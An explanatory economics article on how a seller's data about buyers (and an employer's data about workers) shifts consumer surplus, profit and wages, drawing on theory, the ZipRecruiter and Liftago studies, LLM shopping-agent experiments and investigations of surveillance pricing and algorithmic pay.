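Consumer surplus cannot be negative, because buyers can refuse to buy. Profit cannot be lower than with a *uniform price*, one price for everybody, because the seller can ignore the signal. Consumer surplus and profit together cannot exceed the total gains from trade. On a graph of consumer surplus against profit, these three limits enclose a triangle, and the paper proves that every point in the triangle is the outcome of some segmentation.

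Suppose that buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the product costs nothing to make. The best uniform price is 0.5, at which half the buyers buy. Profit is 0.25 per buyer, consumer surplus is 0.125, and another 0.125 is lost. The triangle has these corners:

| Consumer surplus | Profit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | Buyers lose everything, the seller gains nothing, and half the possible surplus is lost |
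| 0.25 | 0.25 | Everyone buys, and buyers get the whole improvement |
| 0 | 0.5 | Everyone buys at a price equal to their value |

It may seem odd that a monopolist could use data about its customers to set prices and earn nothing extra from it. In the working paper with the same title, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) show how this can happen with five possible values, 1 to 5, which are equally common. With 75 buyers, 15 at each value, the segmentation looks like this:

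| Group | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Value 5 | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 27 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 72 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 36 |

With a uniform price, the seller would charge 3, sell to 45 people and earn 135, and consumer surplus would be 45. In group A, a price of 3 would attract nine buyers and earn 27, the same as selling to all 27 people at a price of 1. In group B, prices of 2 and 3 both earn 72. The seller can therefore charge the lower prices and still earn 135, but now everyone buys and consumer surplus doubles to 90. Groups A and B each contain just enough people with low values to make a low price worthwhile, and the people with higher values benefit from it.

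This kind of indifference can also hurt buyers. Suppose that in a group of 60 people, 30 value the product at 1, 10 value it at 2, 5 value it at 3, 3 value it at 4 and 12 value it at 5. The seller earns 60 from this group at any of the five prices. If it charges 1, everyone buys and buyers gain 77 in total. If it charges 5, only 12 people buy and they gain nothing.

Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, corrects a secondary claim in the 2015 paper, that a segmentation with one fixed price per group can reproduce every outcome. Under the paper's definitions, the claim fails when, for example, the seller picks at random between two equally profitable prices for the same group. The result about the triangle still holds.

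### Which corner the seller heads for

The theorem covers every possible segmentation, so it doesn't determine which one will occur. A seller who chooses its own data will look for the most profitable segmentation, and in the example it earns 0.5 only with perfect information. Suppose the seller can learn which of several equal bands a buyer's value falls into, and charges each band its most profitable price.

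| What the seller learns | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Which half | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.469 |
| Which third | 0.361 | 0.125 | 0.486 |
| Which tenth | 0.453 | 0.046 | 0.499 |
| The exact value | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

Nobody is worse off when the seller learns which half a buyer is in. It still charges 0.5 in the upper half and cuts the price to 0.25 in the lower half, where nobody was buying before. When the seller learns which third a buyer is in, consumer surplus falls back to its level without the signal, and it keeps falling as the bands narrow. As in the earlier posted-price example, finer information mostly moves money from buyers to the seller. But the seller has no reason to stop at halves if better data cost less than the profit they bring.

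The outcome changes little if the seller buys the data from another company. According to the 2013 working paper, an internet company that sells data to sellers wants to sell as much information as possible. A company that wanted to help buyers could release just enough information to reach the corner where buyers do best. It would have to assign people with the same value to different prices at random, as happens in the table of 75 buyers to everyone who values the product at 2 or more. Buyers would still have a reason to hide how much they value the product, because those with higher values pay more on average in the working paper's segmentation.

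*The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination* (Haghpanah and Siegel, 2021) shows that, for a given set of buyer types, buyers could receive the entire gain from an efficient outcome in every market only if a seller with several products would always choose to offer just its best one. If the seller prefers to offer a menu in some markets, as in the two-type example, part of the triangle cannot be achieved.

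### Does output rise?

Older research examines what happens when a firm that charged everyone the same price switches to third-degree discrimination, such as student discounts. Aguirre, Cowan and Vickers (2009), in *Monopoly Price Discrimination and Demand Curvature*, split the change in total surplus into two parts. The *output effect* is positive if the firm sells more in total, because buyers value the extra units at more than they cost to make. The *misallocation effect* is negative, because with different prices some units go to people who value them less than others who go without. So total surplus can rise only if total output rises, which Varian proved in a very general form in 1985.

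Pigou showed in 1920 that switching from a uniform price to separate prices for two groups leaves total output unchanged if demand curves are straight lines and the firm serves both groups at the uniform price. For example, suppose one group buys 10 − p units at price p, the other buys 6 − p, and production is free. With one price, the firm charges 4 and sells 6 units to the first group and 2 to the second. With separate prices of 5 and 3, it sells 5 and 3 units, so the total is still 8. Profit rises from 32 to 34, but consumer surplus falls from 20 to 17, so total surplus falls by 1.

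The two-type market with equal numbers of each type behaves similarly. Up to an accuracy of two thirds, the seller supplies the same average quality as without a signal but gives buyers of the same type different qualities, and total surplus falls. Between two thirds and about 77%, average quality is higher than without a signal, but total surplus is still lower. Higher output is therefore necessary for a gain but does not guarantee one.

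When demand curves are not straight, the outcome depends on how they bend. Robinson observed in 1933 that raising a price where demand is concave drives away few buyers, while cutting a price where demand is convex attracts many. Aguirre and colleagues turn this into conditions that hold for most demand curves economists use. Separate prices lower total surplus if, at the uniform price, demand is at least as convex in the group whose price rises as in the other group. They raise total surplus if the two separate prices are close together and inverse demand (price as a function of quantity) is sufficiently more convex in the group whose price falls. This second condition depends on how much of a small cost increase the firm passes on to each group, so an economist could check it without estimating the whole demand curve.

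All these conditions assume that the firm serves both groups at the uniform price. If the second group's demand is 4 − p instead of 6 − p, the firm earns more by charging 5 and selling only to the first group. Separate prices then let it sell to the second group at 2 without raising the price for the first. Profit rises from 25 to 29, and consumer surplus rises from 12.5 to 14.5.

### When more data always help or always harm

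Regulators usually do not know how much a firm already knows or what it could learn next. *Good Data and Bad Data* (Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh, 2025) therefore looks for markets in which more information moves surplus in the same direction wherever the firm starts. It calls information *monotonically bad* if every refinement of every segmentation lowers surplus, and *monotonically good* if every refinement raises it. Surplus can mean consumer surplus, total surplus or another weighted average of consumer surplus and profit.

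In their model, a buyer's type is everything that anyone could find out about the buyer. Even a firm that knew the type would face a demand curve instead of a single value, because people with identical profiles still differ in what they would pay. Information is monotonically good or bad only if the market meets three conditions:

- At the price that the firm would choose for any one type, some but not all buyers of every other type would buy.
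- Every type's demand curve, over the relevant prices, is a weighted sum of the same two curves, which belong to the types with the lowest and highest monopoly prices.
- In a market with only those two types, information is already monotonically good or bad.

With straight demand curves θ − p, the first condition means that the largest θ can be at most twice the smallest. The groups with demands of 10 − p and 6 − p meet it. A third group with demand 8 − p would fit as well, because its curve is the average of the other two. In such markets, more information lowers both consumer and total surplus. It raises a weighted average of consumer surplus and profit only if the weight on consumer surplus is below 0.4.

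The groups with demands of 10 − p and 4 − p don't meet the first condition, so the effect depends on the starting point. With one group of each kind, separate prices make both the firm and its buyers better off. With three groups of the second kind for each one of the first kind, the firm already sells to every group at a price of 2.75, and separate prices reduce total surplus from 58.9 to 55.5. A regulator who knows both demand curves also needs to know how the firm currently groups its customers.

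Farboodi and colleagues trace the result to three effects of a finer segmentation:

- It spreads out the prices that people of the same type pay.
- It directs more of the price cuts to the type with the lower monopoly price.
- It can make the price cuts larger or smaller than the price rises.

Buyers as a group can gain from every increase in the signal's accuracy when the type that gets most of the price cuts also buys more. Suppose one type's demand is 8 − p + 10/p, the other's is 10 − p, and there are equal numbers of each. The seller charges 4.5 if it sets a uniform price, and 4 and 5 if it prices to each type separately. The first type gains 3.05 from the lower price, while the second loses 2.63 from the higher one.

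Constant-elasticity demand, which economists often use in applied work, shows how strict these definitions are. Aguirre and colleagues find that fully separating two groups with this kind of demand lowers total surplus if their elasticities differ by no more than one. Farboodi and colleagues find that information is monotonically bad only if the elasticities differ by no more than a half. If the difference is between a half and one, full separation lowers total surplus, but some intermediate improvement in the firm's information would raise it.

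Information can also raise total surplus while hurting buyers. But whenever it helps buyers, it also raises total surplus, because it never reduces the seller's profit.

There is no such guarantee when data could reveal what each person would pay. As each type's demand curve approaches a single value, the firm's best price for a high-value type rises above anything a lower type would pay, so the market fails the first condition. Some improvements in the firm's information then help buyers and others harm them, which is consistent with the surplus triangle.

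### What prices and quantities reveal

All these tests require some knowledge of demand curves. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare*, ask what an outsider could learn from sales records alone. The outsider sees the price and quantity sold under uniform pricing, then the prices and quantities sold after the firm segments the market. The method assumes that demand and unit costs have not changed and that the firm chose the most profitable prices both times.

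The outsider can first check whether the data fit this story. In the simplest case, with no production costs, total revenue must not have fallen, because the firm has more information than before. The old revenue must also be at least what the firm would certainly have earned by charging everyone any one of the new prices. If either check fails, something else explains the price differences, such as a change in costs or a firm that is still learning about demand.

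In one of their examples, rescaled here, a firm used to sell 100 units at a price of 10. After segmenting the market, it sells 70 units at 8 and 40 units at 12. The 40 units at 12 bring in 480, and because the firm chose that price, no other price could earn more from that group. At the old price of 10, the group would therefore have bought at most 48 units. The other group must have bought at least 52 of the original 100, and those buyers now save 2 per unit, a gain of at least 104. The same argument at every price between 10 and 12 shows that the high-price group lost at most 87.5. Buyers as a whole therefore gained at least 16.5, and a similar calculation puts their gain at no more than 45.

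If the firm instead sells the 40 units at 24, with the other figures unchanged, buyers certainly lose, by between 435 and 626, while the firm's revenue rises by 520. Total surplus could rise by as much as 85 or fall by as much as 106, so the records don't show whether society gains. Total sales rise from 100 to 110 units in both cases, so an output test would give the same result for both.

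## What happened when real data were used to personalise prices?

Two studies come closest to answering this. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, ran price experiments on business customers of ZipRecruiter, an American recruitment website. Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, used records from Liftago, a ride-hailing app in Prague, to simulate prices tailored to each rider. In both, personalised prices earned the firm 8 to 19% more than the best uniform price. Most buyers gained but buyers as a group lost, although neither firm came close to taking the whole surplus.

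### Ten prices at random

ZipRecruiter matches job seekers with employers and charges only the employers, who pay a monthly subscription. In 2015, a small employer with one to three jobs to fill paid $99 a month. Before seeing a price, a new employer had to provide details such as the state, type of company, job category and benefits on offer.

For a month from late August 2015, the site showed each of 7,867 new employers one of ten prices, picked at random. Randomising avoided a bias in ordinary sales records, where prices are often high because demand is high, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. The table shows six of the ten prices, with revenue calculated from the rounded shares.

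| Monthly price | Share who subscribed | Revenue per prospect |
|---|---|---|
| $19 | 36% | $7 |
| $99 | 24% | $24 |
| $199 | 18% | $36 |
| $249 | 17% | $42 |
| $299 | 13% | $39 |
| $399 | 11% | $44 |

The site lost only a quarter of its subscribers when the price doubled from $99 to $199. Serving an extra subscriber costs almost nothing, so nearly all of the additional revenue is profit.

To get from these averages to individual prices, Dubé and Misra fitted a model in which an employer subscribes at price p with probability

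1 / (1 + e^−(a + bp)).

Here a measures how attractive the service is to that employer, and b, which is normally negative, measures how strongly the price puts it off. Each depends on the employer's answers, coded as 133 yes-or-no variables. That makes 266 possible effects for fewer than 8,000 employers, so a plain fit would pick up many coincidental patterns. The researchers used the LASSO, a machine-learning method that penalizes the size of each effect and so sets the weak ones to zero. To account for uncertainty in the model's estimates, they repeated the fit 100 times with different random weights on the employers, then chose the price that earned the most on average across the 100 versions.

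According to the model, the best uniform price was $327, which would raise revenue per prospect by 55%, from $25.09 to $39.01. Personal prices would raise it by a further 19%, to $46.57. They ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277, so all of them were above the original price of $99.

About a quarter of the personal prices were above $399, the highest price in the experiment, so the model was extrapolating for those employers. ZipRecruiter's managers said they were unlikely to charge more than $499. Capped at that level, personal prices would bring in $42.21 per prospect, 8% more than the uniform price.

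### The check on new customers

Many studies of personalised pricing stop at predictions like these, but Dubé and Misra tested theirs on 5,315 new small employers in October and November 2015. About a quarter saw a price of $99, another quarter saw $249, and the rest saw a personal price of at most $499. The company preferred $249 to $327 because it expected to lose little profit by charging less, and other firms in the industry charged similar prices.

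| | $99 | $249 | Personal price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who subscribed | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| Revenue per prospect | $22.57 | $37.79 | $41.59 |
| Revenue the model predicted | $25.50 | $38.37 | $41.05 |

The predictions were close to the actual results. Personal prices earned 10% more than a uniform price of $249, although some of that gap could be due to chance. When Dubé and Misra resampled their data, they estimated an 87% probability that personal prices earn more.

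These are the only results in either study from customers who actually faced personal prices. ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249 and kept it there until at least May 2021, rather than building on these results straight away. It later introduced a menu of prices, with $249 for the basic product.

### What the employers lost

Nobody can observe the most an employer would have paid, so the consumer surplus figures come from the estimated demand curves. Revenue is used as a proxy for profit.

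| Per prospect | Revenue | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price of $327 | $39.01 | $95.22 | $134.23 |
| Personal prices | $46.57 | $71.41 | $117.98 |
| Personal prices, at most $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 | $135.49 |

Without the cap, personal prices cut consumer surplus by 25%, a loss about three times the firm's gain. With the cap, consumer surplus falls by 2% and total surplus rises slightly. The difference comes from the minority of employers whose personal price was above $499. The 25% estimate therefore depends heavily on the model's assumptions about untested prices and is less reliable than the 2% estimate.

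The estimated loss to consumers also depends on the uniform price used as the baseline. Capped personal prices reduce consumer surplus by 11% relative to the $249 that ZipRecruiter actually charged. In an earlier version with slightly different estimates, Dubé and Misra (2017) also compared personal prices with the original $99 and found that consumer surplus fell by 47%. Going by their figures, roughly two thirds of that loss came from raising the uniform price and one third from personalising it.

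Even without the cap, 63% of employers would have paid less than $327. These were more often small companies hiring part-time staff, while those that would have paid more tended to be larger and to offer full-time jobs with benefits. On average, the employers facing higher prices would have lost far more than the others gained. Someone who cares most about the employers with the least surplus might still prefer personalised prices. When Dubé and Misra measure consumer welfare by the harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the smallest values, it rises by 39%.

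### Restricting the data

Privacy laws limit what a firm may know about its customers. To test whether every such limit helps buyers, Dubé and Misra sorted the employers' answers into six groups and calculated the best prices for 62 combinations of groups that the firm might be allowed to use.

All 62 combinations raised profit and lowered consumer surplus relative to the uniform price, although the surplus triangle shows that some segmentations can, in theory, make buyers better off. The best combination for employers used only the type of employment and the number of jobs, and it cut their surplus by 13%. The worst cut it by about 30%, more than the 25% they lost when the firm used all the data.

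Some restrictions on the data therefore hurt employers. When the firm could use only the job category, employers were more than $1 per prospect worse off than when it could also use the type of employment, the type of company and the number of jobs. More detail can let the firm split a group that faces a high price and charge part of it less. But stopping the firm from using the employer's state or the job category could raise consumer surplus.

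The amounts are small, though. Employers were only 1.4% better off when the firm used all six groups of answers than when it used one of the restricted combinations. Across all the combinations, consumer surplus tended to fall as the firm used more data. The study shows that a badly chosen restriction can hurt buyers, but not that restrictions usually do.

### Cab rides in Prague

Unlike ZipRecruiter, the taxi app Liftago has a history of each customer's choices. When a rider requests a trip, the app typically invites four nearby taxi drivers to bid. The rider sees each bid's price and waiting time, then picks one or declines them all. Liftago keeps 10% of the fare. Buchholz and colleagues had records of 1.9 million requests by about 114,000 riders between 2016 and 2018.

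These choices reveal how riders weigh time against money. For example, a rider who takes an $8 cab arriving in ten minutes over an otherwise identical $9 cab arriving in four values the six minutes at less than a dollar. Buchholz and colleagues used many such choices to estimate each rider's sensitivity to price and waiting. They also inferred drivers' costs from the drivers' bids. Riders valued an hour of waiting at about $14 on average, and the top quarter valued it 3.5 times as highly as the bottom quarter. Most of the variation came from lasting differences between riders, and little of it from the time or place of the trip.

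Liftago never charged personal prices, so Buchholz and colleagues used real choices and bids to simulate what would happen if the platform set all the prices itself on its most common route between 7pm and midnight. They compared the actual auction with three alternatives. In the first, the price of a trip does not depend on who the rider is. In the second, it depends on the rider's sensitivity to both price and waiting. In the third, the platform knows nothing about individual riders but can charge more for cabs that arrive sooner.

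| | Auction | Uniform pricing | Personal prices | Prices by waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that lead to a trip | 62.6% | 47.1% | 50.5% | 47.8% |
| Average fare | $6.18 | $6.63 | $6.57 | $6.51 |
| Platform's profit | $0.42m | $1.17m | $1.26m | $1.18m |
| Riders' surplus | $1.11m | $0.74m | $0.72m | $0.75m |
| Drivers' profit | $1.09m | $0.26m | $0.29m | $0.25m |
| Total surplus | $2.62m | $2.17m | $2.28m | $2.18m |

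The switch to uniform pricing, which uses no data about riders, causes by far the largest change. Drivers no longer compete on price, so the platform can charge riders more and pay drivers less. Its profit nearly triples, and riders lose a third of their surplus. Personalising the prices then raises the platform's profit by about 8% and lowers riders' surplus by another 2 to 3%. It also raises total surplus by 5%, because some riders who would have turned down the uniform price now get a price they accept. As at ZipRecruiter, customers lose more when a firm starts using its market power than when it goes on to personalise its prices.

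Personalised prices leave 62.5% of riders better off than uniform pricing does. Surplus nearly triples for the riders most sensitive to both price and waiting, while the least sensitive lose about half of theirs.

The last column of the table shows a screening menu, from which riders in a hurry choose the faster, more expensive cab. The menu earns the platform almost as much as it would earn if it knew each rider's sensitivity to waiting, and riders do slightly better than under uniform pricing. But riders' choices of waiting time do not reveal their sensitivity to price, and most of the profit from personal data comes from knowing that sensitivity.

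The simulation probably overstates what a real platform could earn from its data. It assumes the platform knows each rider's sensitivities exactly, but the records contain only about 17 requests per rider. It also assumes riders do not start choosing slower, cheaper cabs to qualify for lower prices later. *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, the researchers' summary of their work in Microeconomic Insights, points out that the simulation also assumes drivers do not leave. This is reasonable for Liftago, which provides a small share of drivers' earnings, but less so for a larger platform.

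### How much was left to take

At ZipRecruiter, personal prices based on all the employers' answers earned only 30% of what perfect price discrimination would, compared with about 25% for the uniform price. Even without the cap, employers kept about 60% of the total surplus. In the Liftago simulation, riders kept 32%, even though the platform knew their tastes exactly.

In both cases, customers who look identical to the firm still differ in what they will pay, and the same rider may value a cab more on one evening than on another. Dubé and Misra also tested their model on employers whose data they had held back, and its predictions of whether each would subscribe were right 76.9% of the time. But about 77% of employers in the first experiment declined, so predicting that nobody would subscribe would have been right about as often. The model was useful for setting prices because it identified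 groups more or less likely to buy, even though it could rarely predict what a particular employer would do.

### Can newer models predict more?

Before these studies, economists doubted that data about customers' characteristics were worth much for pricing. In the best-known estimate, which Dubé and Misra quote, Shiller (2015) found that tailoring prices to demographics alone would have raised Netflix's profit by 0.8%, but that browsing histories were much more informative. ZipRecruiter's gain may have been larger because it asked employers directly about the job they wanted to fill.

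Language models can now draw on much richer material, including conversations. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent shopped for headphones for an invented consumer. The agent received a description of the consumer, such as a consultant who travels often, but no budget. The researchers wrote each description to suggest one of six values, between $50 and $500, for the most the consumer would pay. A second model then read the agent's conversation with the seller and estimated that maximum.

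Its estimates rose almost one for one with the intended values, with an average error of $48, compared with about $117 from guessing $175 every time. The average error was $92 when the agent had a secret dollar budget but no description of the consumer. Deleting the consumer's occupation, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations made little difference, because the agent's questions and hesitations still revealed the price range.

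An average error of $48 is still large compared with an average value of $217. If the errors were spread evenly, as in the earlier posted-price example, buyers would keep close to 30% of what the product is worth to them. The experiment also had no real buyers. It shows that one model can recover a price range that researchers had written into another model's instructions. A model cannot learn about differences between real people from a description that omits those differences.

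Tests on real people have had weaker results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies of "digital twins", language models meant to answer as a particular person would. The researchers gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions, including some about prices, then put new questions to both the person and the twin. On average, the correlation between their answers was only 0.20. The twins' answers were also no closer to the people's, on average, than answers from models given only 14 demographic facts.

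A correlation of 0.20 means that the prediction accounts for 4% of the variation between people. If customers' values had a standard deviation of 20, as in the earlier example, this signal would reduce the firm's uncertainty only to 19.6. However, few of the questions in these studies were about what people would pay, and models have improved since 2025.

Two papers from autumn 2026 suggest that the gap has not closed. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites a benchmark of 31,865 real online shopping sessions on which language models using only prompts were poor at predicting shoppers' next actions. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) notes that little is known about how digital twins perform in real marketing. None of this work compares a language model's estimate with what a real customer went on to pay, the comparison a seller would need. Firms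 may have run such tests privately.

### Who charges personal prices today?

News reports often use "surveillance pricing" for three different practices. In a *random price test*, chance decides which price a customer sees, as in ZipRecruiter's first experiment. A *group discount* is third-degree price discrimination, like a student discount. An *individual price* depends on data about the particular customer. Random price tests can lead to individual prices, as they did at ZipRecruiter, which needed only a month of random prices to work out its individual ones.

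Group discounts are common, and companies have tested random prices since at least 2000. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) cites a statement that Amazon issued about its own tests in September of that year. Individual prices are much harder to find. Dubé and Misra quote a 2015 report in which the White House's economic advisers wrote that examples "remain fairly limited", and they describe the current extent of the practice as unknown.

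In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered several companies that supply pricing tools or advice to hand over documents. Today's General Counsel's *FTC Report Examines Surveillance Pricing and Its Impact on Consumers* (2025) lists six: Mastercard, Accenture, PROS, Bloomreach, Revionics and McKinsey. The FTC published its first findings in January 2025 in its *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025). It said in a press release that sellers can use details such as a person's precise location and browsing history to target prices. Staff also found that companies can track behaviour as detailed as mouse movements on a web page.

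The findings concern what the tools can do. FTC staff wrote in a post that the tools "can influence" the price that a person or an audience sees, which covers group prices as well as individual ones. The documents came from suppliers of the tools, so they could not show how many shoppers had paid a different price because of their data. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who voted against publishing the findings so early, made a similar objection. In his dissent, he quoted the staff's admission that they had much more work to do, particularly on identifying effects on prices.

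Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price*, published in December 2025, describes a test of prices on the grocery-delivery service Instacart. Groundwork, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union recruited 437 shoppers in four US cities, who added the same items from the same store to their carts at the same time. Researchers then compared the prices on their screens. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Study found Instacart showed different prices to different shoppers*, nearly three quarters of the items appeared at two to five different prices, and the total for a basket varied by 7% on average. 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025) reports that a box of crackers in one Seattle store cost some shoppers $3.99 and others $4.89.

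This proves that shoppers saw different prices, but not that the prices depended on who they were. Random tests would produce the same pattern, and what is known about the programme suggests that it used them. Gardner and Gedye (2026), two of the investigators, note in *Same Cart Different Price* that Instacart bought Eversight, which runs AI price tests, in 2022. Instacart responded to the investigation by saying that "these tests are not dynamic pricing" and that ten retailers ran them in its app (CBS, 2025). On 22 December, Instacart announced the end of the programme, which was supposed to help retailers learn what customers would pay (Associated Press, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025).

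The distinction affects how much harm the tests could have done. The investigators estimated that such pricing could cost a family up to $1,200 a year. If the system sets each price independently at random, a family sees high prices on some items and low prices on others, and most of the difference evens out over a year. A family would lose year after year only if the system kept showing it the higher prices, as individual pricing does to customers the firm expects to pay more.

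The price comparisons also cannot show whether shoppers as a group gained or lost. Thereze and Vaidya's method requires the quantities sold at each price, before and after the change. The volunteers did not buy anything, and only Instacart and its retailers have the sales records.

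## Does the same hold for workers and their pay?

In theory, the same holds for workers. An employer that knew the lowest wage each worker would accept could hire everyone worth hiring and leave them no better off than if they had refused. In practice, setting pay for each worker is harder than setting a price for each shopper, because employers need workers to make an effort as well as accept the job, and workers who get new offers every day can turn some down to get better ones. Most of the evidence comes from ride-hailing apps. Researchers have shown that one app favours drivers who work long hours, but not that any app works out the least each driver would accept and bases pay on it.

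### One wage or many

*Monopsony* is the power over wages that an employer has when its workers have few alternatives. A monopsonist hires fewer people than a competitive market would to keep its wage down, just as a monopolist sells less to keep its price up. Here a worker's type is the lowest wage they would accept, and any pay above that is their information rent.

Suppose each worker produces output worth 20, and the lowest acceptable wages are spread evenly from 10 to 20. If the employer pays everyone the same wage w, a share (w − 10)/10 of workers accept, so profit per potential worker is

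(20 − w)(w − 10)/10.

The employer's profit is highest at a wage of 15, which half the workers accept. Raising the wage to 16 would attract another tenth of them and earn 4 on each, a gain of 0.4. But it would also add 1 to the pay of the half already hired, a cost of 0.5.

| Per potential worker | Share hired | Profit | Workers' gains | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wage of 15 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
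| Employer knows which half a worker is in | 3/4 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 0.31 |
| Employer knows each worker's type | all | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Competition, wage of 20 | all | 0 | 5 | 0 |

As with buyers, rough data can help workers. In the second row, the employer still pays 15 to those who would accept less, and offers 17.5 to the rest, half of whom take the job.

The workers who lose most from exact data are those who would work for the least. Someone who would accept 10 gains 5 when everyone is paid 15, but nothing when each worker is paid the least they would accept. Some of these workers enjoy the job, but others have no savings or no other offer. Among buyers, the biggest losers are those who value the product most, and they are often wealthier.

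### Effort, repeated offers and shared information

An employer may know a worker's type exactly but not see how hard the worker tries. Suppose working hard costs the worker 2 and gives a 90% chance of a good result, compared with 50% for slacking. The employer pays a bonus for a good result and cannot fine the worker for a bad one. Hard work raises the chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 5 to make the effort worthwhile. With a bonus of 5, a hard-working worker earns 4.5 on average and keeps 2.5 after the cost of the effort.

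Monitoring can shrink this rent. If software correctly classifies hard work 90% of the time and misclassifies slacking as hard work 10% of the time, a bonus of 2.5 is enough, and the worker's rent falls to 0.25. To take the whole surplus, an employer that cannot impose fines therefore needs accurate signals of both type and effort.

Repeated offers give workers a reason to hide their type. Kala (2026) studies this in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* with a two-period model adapted from Hart and Tirole (1988). An app offers a driver pay for one trip, sees whether the driver accepts, and then makes an offer for a second trip.

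Suppose passengers pay 20 per trip, 70% of drivers would accept 10, and the other 30%, the choosy drivers, would accept nothing below 14. Everyone values money from the second trip at 90% of money from the first. A driver who accepts a low first offer reveals that they would work for 10, so the app will pay them only 10 next time. If they refuse, the app will take them for a choosy driver and pay them 14. To get these drivers to accept the first trip, the app therefore has to pay them 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.60. Choosy drivers refuse that offer and get 14 for the second trip, while the others get 10. A driver who thought only about the current trip would accept 10 for the first trip and miss out on the extra 3.60.

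A driver with many trips ahead gains even more by passing for choosy. Kala cites Hart and Tirole's result that, if the firm cannot commit to its future offers, the outcome approaches one without discrimination as the relationship gets longer. *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* reaches the opposite conclusion, that in a long relationship the employer learns the worker's type completely and rents fall to zero. The results differ because the signal in Kala's model is the worker's own decision to accept or refuse, whereas in Zhang and Zhang's model workers cannot influence the signal, or penalties deter them from trying.

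Refusing is a good strategy only if drivers can afford to wait and trust the app to keep sending offers. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) held a workshop with 15 British Uber drivers. Some suspected that the app sent them less work after they turned trips down, and one described accepting unsuitable trips for this reason.

Workers can also learn from each other. Drivers can compare offers and pool their records, while a shopper rarely knows what other customers paid. The studies by Kala and by Binns and colleagues both relied on data that drivers volunteered. Such comparisons can show drivers which offers are worth refusing, though Uber limits what they can find out. According to Binns and colleagues, Uber bars British drivers from asking passengers what they paid, and it did not begin telling drivers its average weekly share of fares until December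 2024.

### A simulated labour platform

Zhang and Zhang test their theory on a simulated labour platform, where about 30% of workers have high ability, 20% medium and 50% low. Employers either rely on résumés and past evaluations or also get AI-generated signals about ability and effort. They give 80% as an example of the signals' accuracy when describing a simpler run with one worker at a time. The main simulation repeats the hiring over five to ten rounds in three kinds of market. The market they call a "monopoly" has a few employers with greater control, rather than a single employer.

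| Change in welfare from AI signals | Competition | Oligopoly | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ability | +1.86 | +0.52 | −0.55 |
| Medium ability | +0.66 | +0.23 | +0.09 |
| Low ability | +0.22 | +0.13 | +0.02 |

Welfare, weighted by the number of workers of each type, rises by 0.80 under competition and falls by 0.14 under monopoly. Zhang and Zhang write that medium-ability workers also lose under monopoly, but their table shows a small gain. The gain for low-ability workers is too small to distinguish from chance.

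These results do not support the paper's claim that a monopolist with accurate signals approaches the first-best. They do not refute it either, because the claim is about nearly perfect signals, and a signal that is 80% accurate is wrong about one worker in five. The simulation also does not match the losses that moderately accurate signals can cause in the standard model, which come from worse terms for the less efficient type. In the simulation, only high-ability workers lose.

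The simulated employers also do not seem to maximise profit. In the run with one worker at a time, AI signals cut their profit on a high-ability worker from 2.97 to 2.77 and on a medium-ability worker from 0.68 to 0.20, while their loss on a low-ability worker shrank only from 0.25 to 0.20. Employers could have earned more by ignoring the signals. The appendix defines market efficiency as workers' total pay relative to employers' total payments, which does not measure the gains from trade. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about either monopoly or competition.

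### Variable pay or personal pay?

The phrase "algorithmic wage discrimination" comes from the law professor Veena Dubal. Her *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) draws on several years of fieldwork among on-demand workers who were organising for better conditions. In the LPE Project's *The House Always Wins*, she describes the practice as using detailed data to produce "unpredictable, variable, and personalized pay", and as price discrimination carried over from consumers to workers.

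But pay can vary unpredictably without being personal. An algorithm might set higher pay for a trip at rush hour, or lower pay per mile for a long trip, and still offer the same amount to any driver nearby. Pay is personal only if two drivers would get different offers for the same trip at the same moment because of the data the app has about them. Fieldwork can document how drivers experience their pay, but drivers cannot see what goes into the algorithm.

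In the early 2020s, Uber began replacing its US drivers' fixed rates per mile and minute with "upfront" pay offers for each trip. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told The Markup that such a system could learn the lowest rate a driver would take (*Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities*, 2022). He said he had no evidence that Uber was doing this, and that secrecy made it impossible to check.

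Uber's own statements have added to the suspicion. Chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi told investors on a February 2024 call, quoted by Binns and colleagues, about "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences or "behavioral patterns". A spokesperson then told Computer Weekly, in *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses 'behavioural patterns'*, that Khosrowshahi had meant drivers' preferences, and that it was "categorically false" that Uber set individual prices from personal data. The two statements can both be true, because Uber could match drivers to trips they like without paying them differently. In its *Pricing Principles*, Uber also promises consumers that it will not personalise prices, but it does not mention drivers' pay.

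### What drivers' records show

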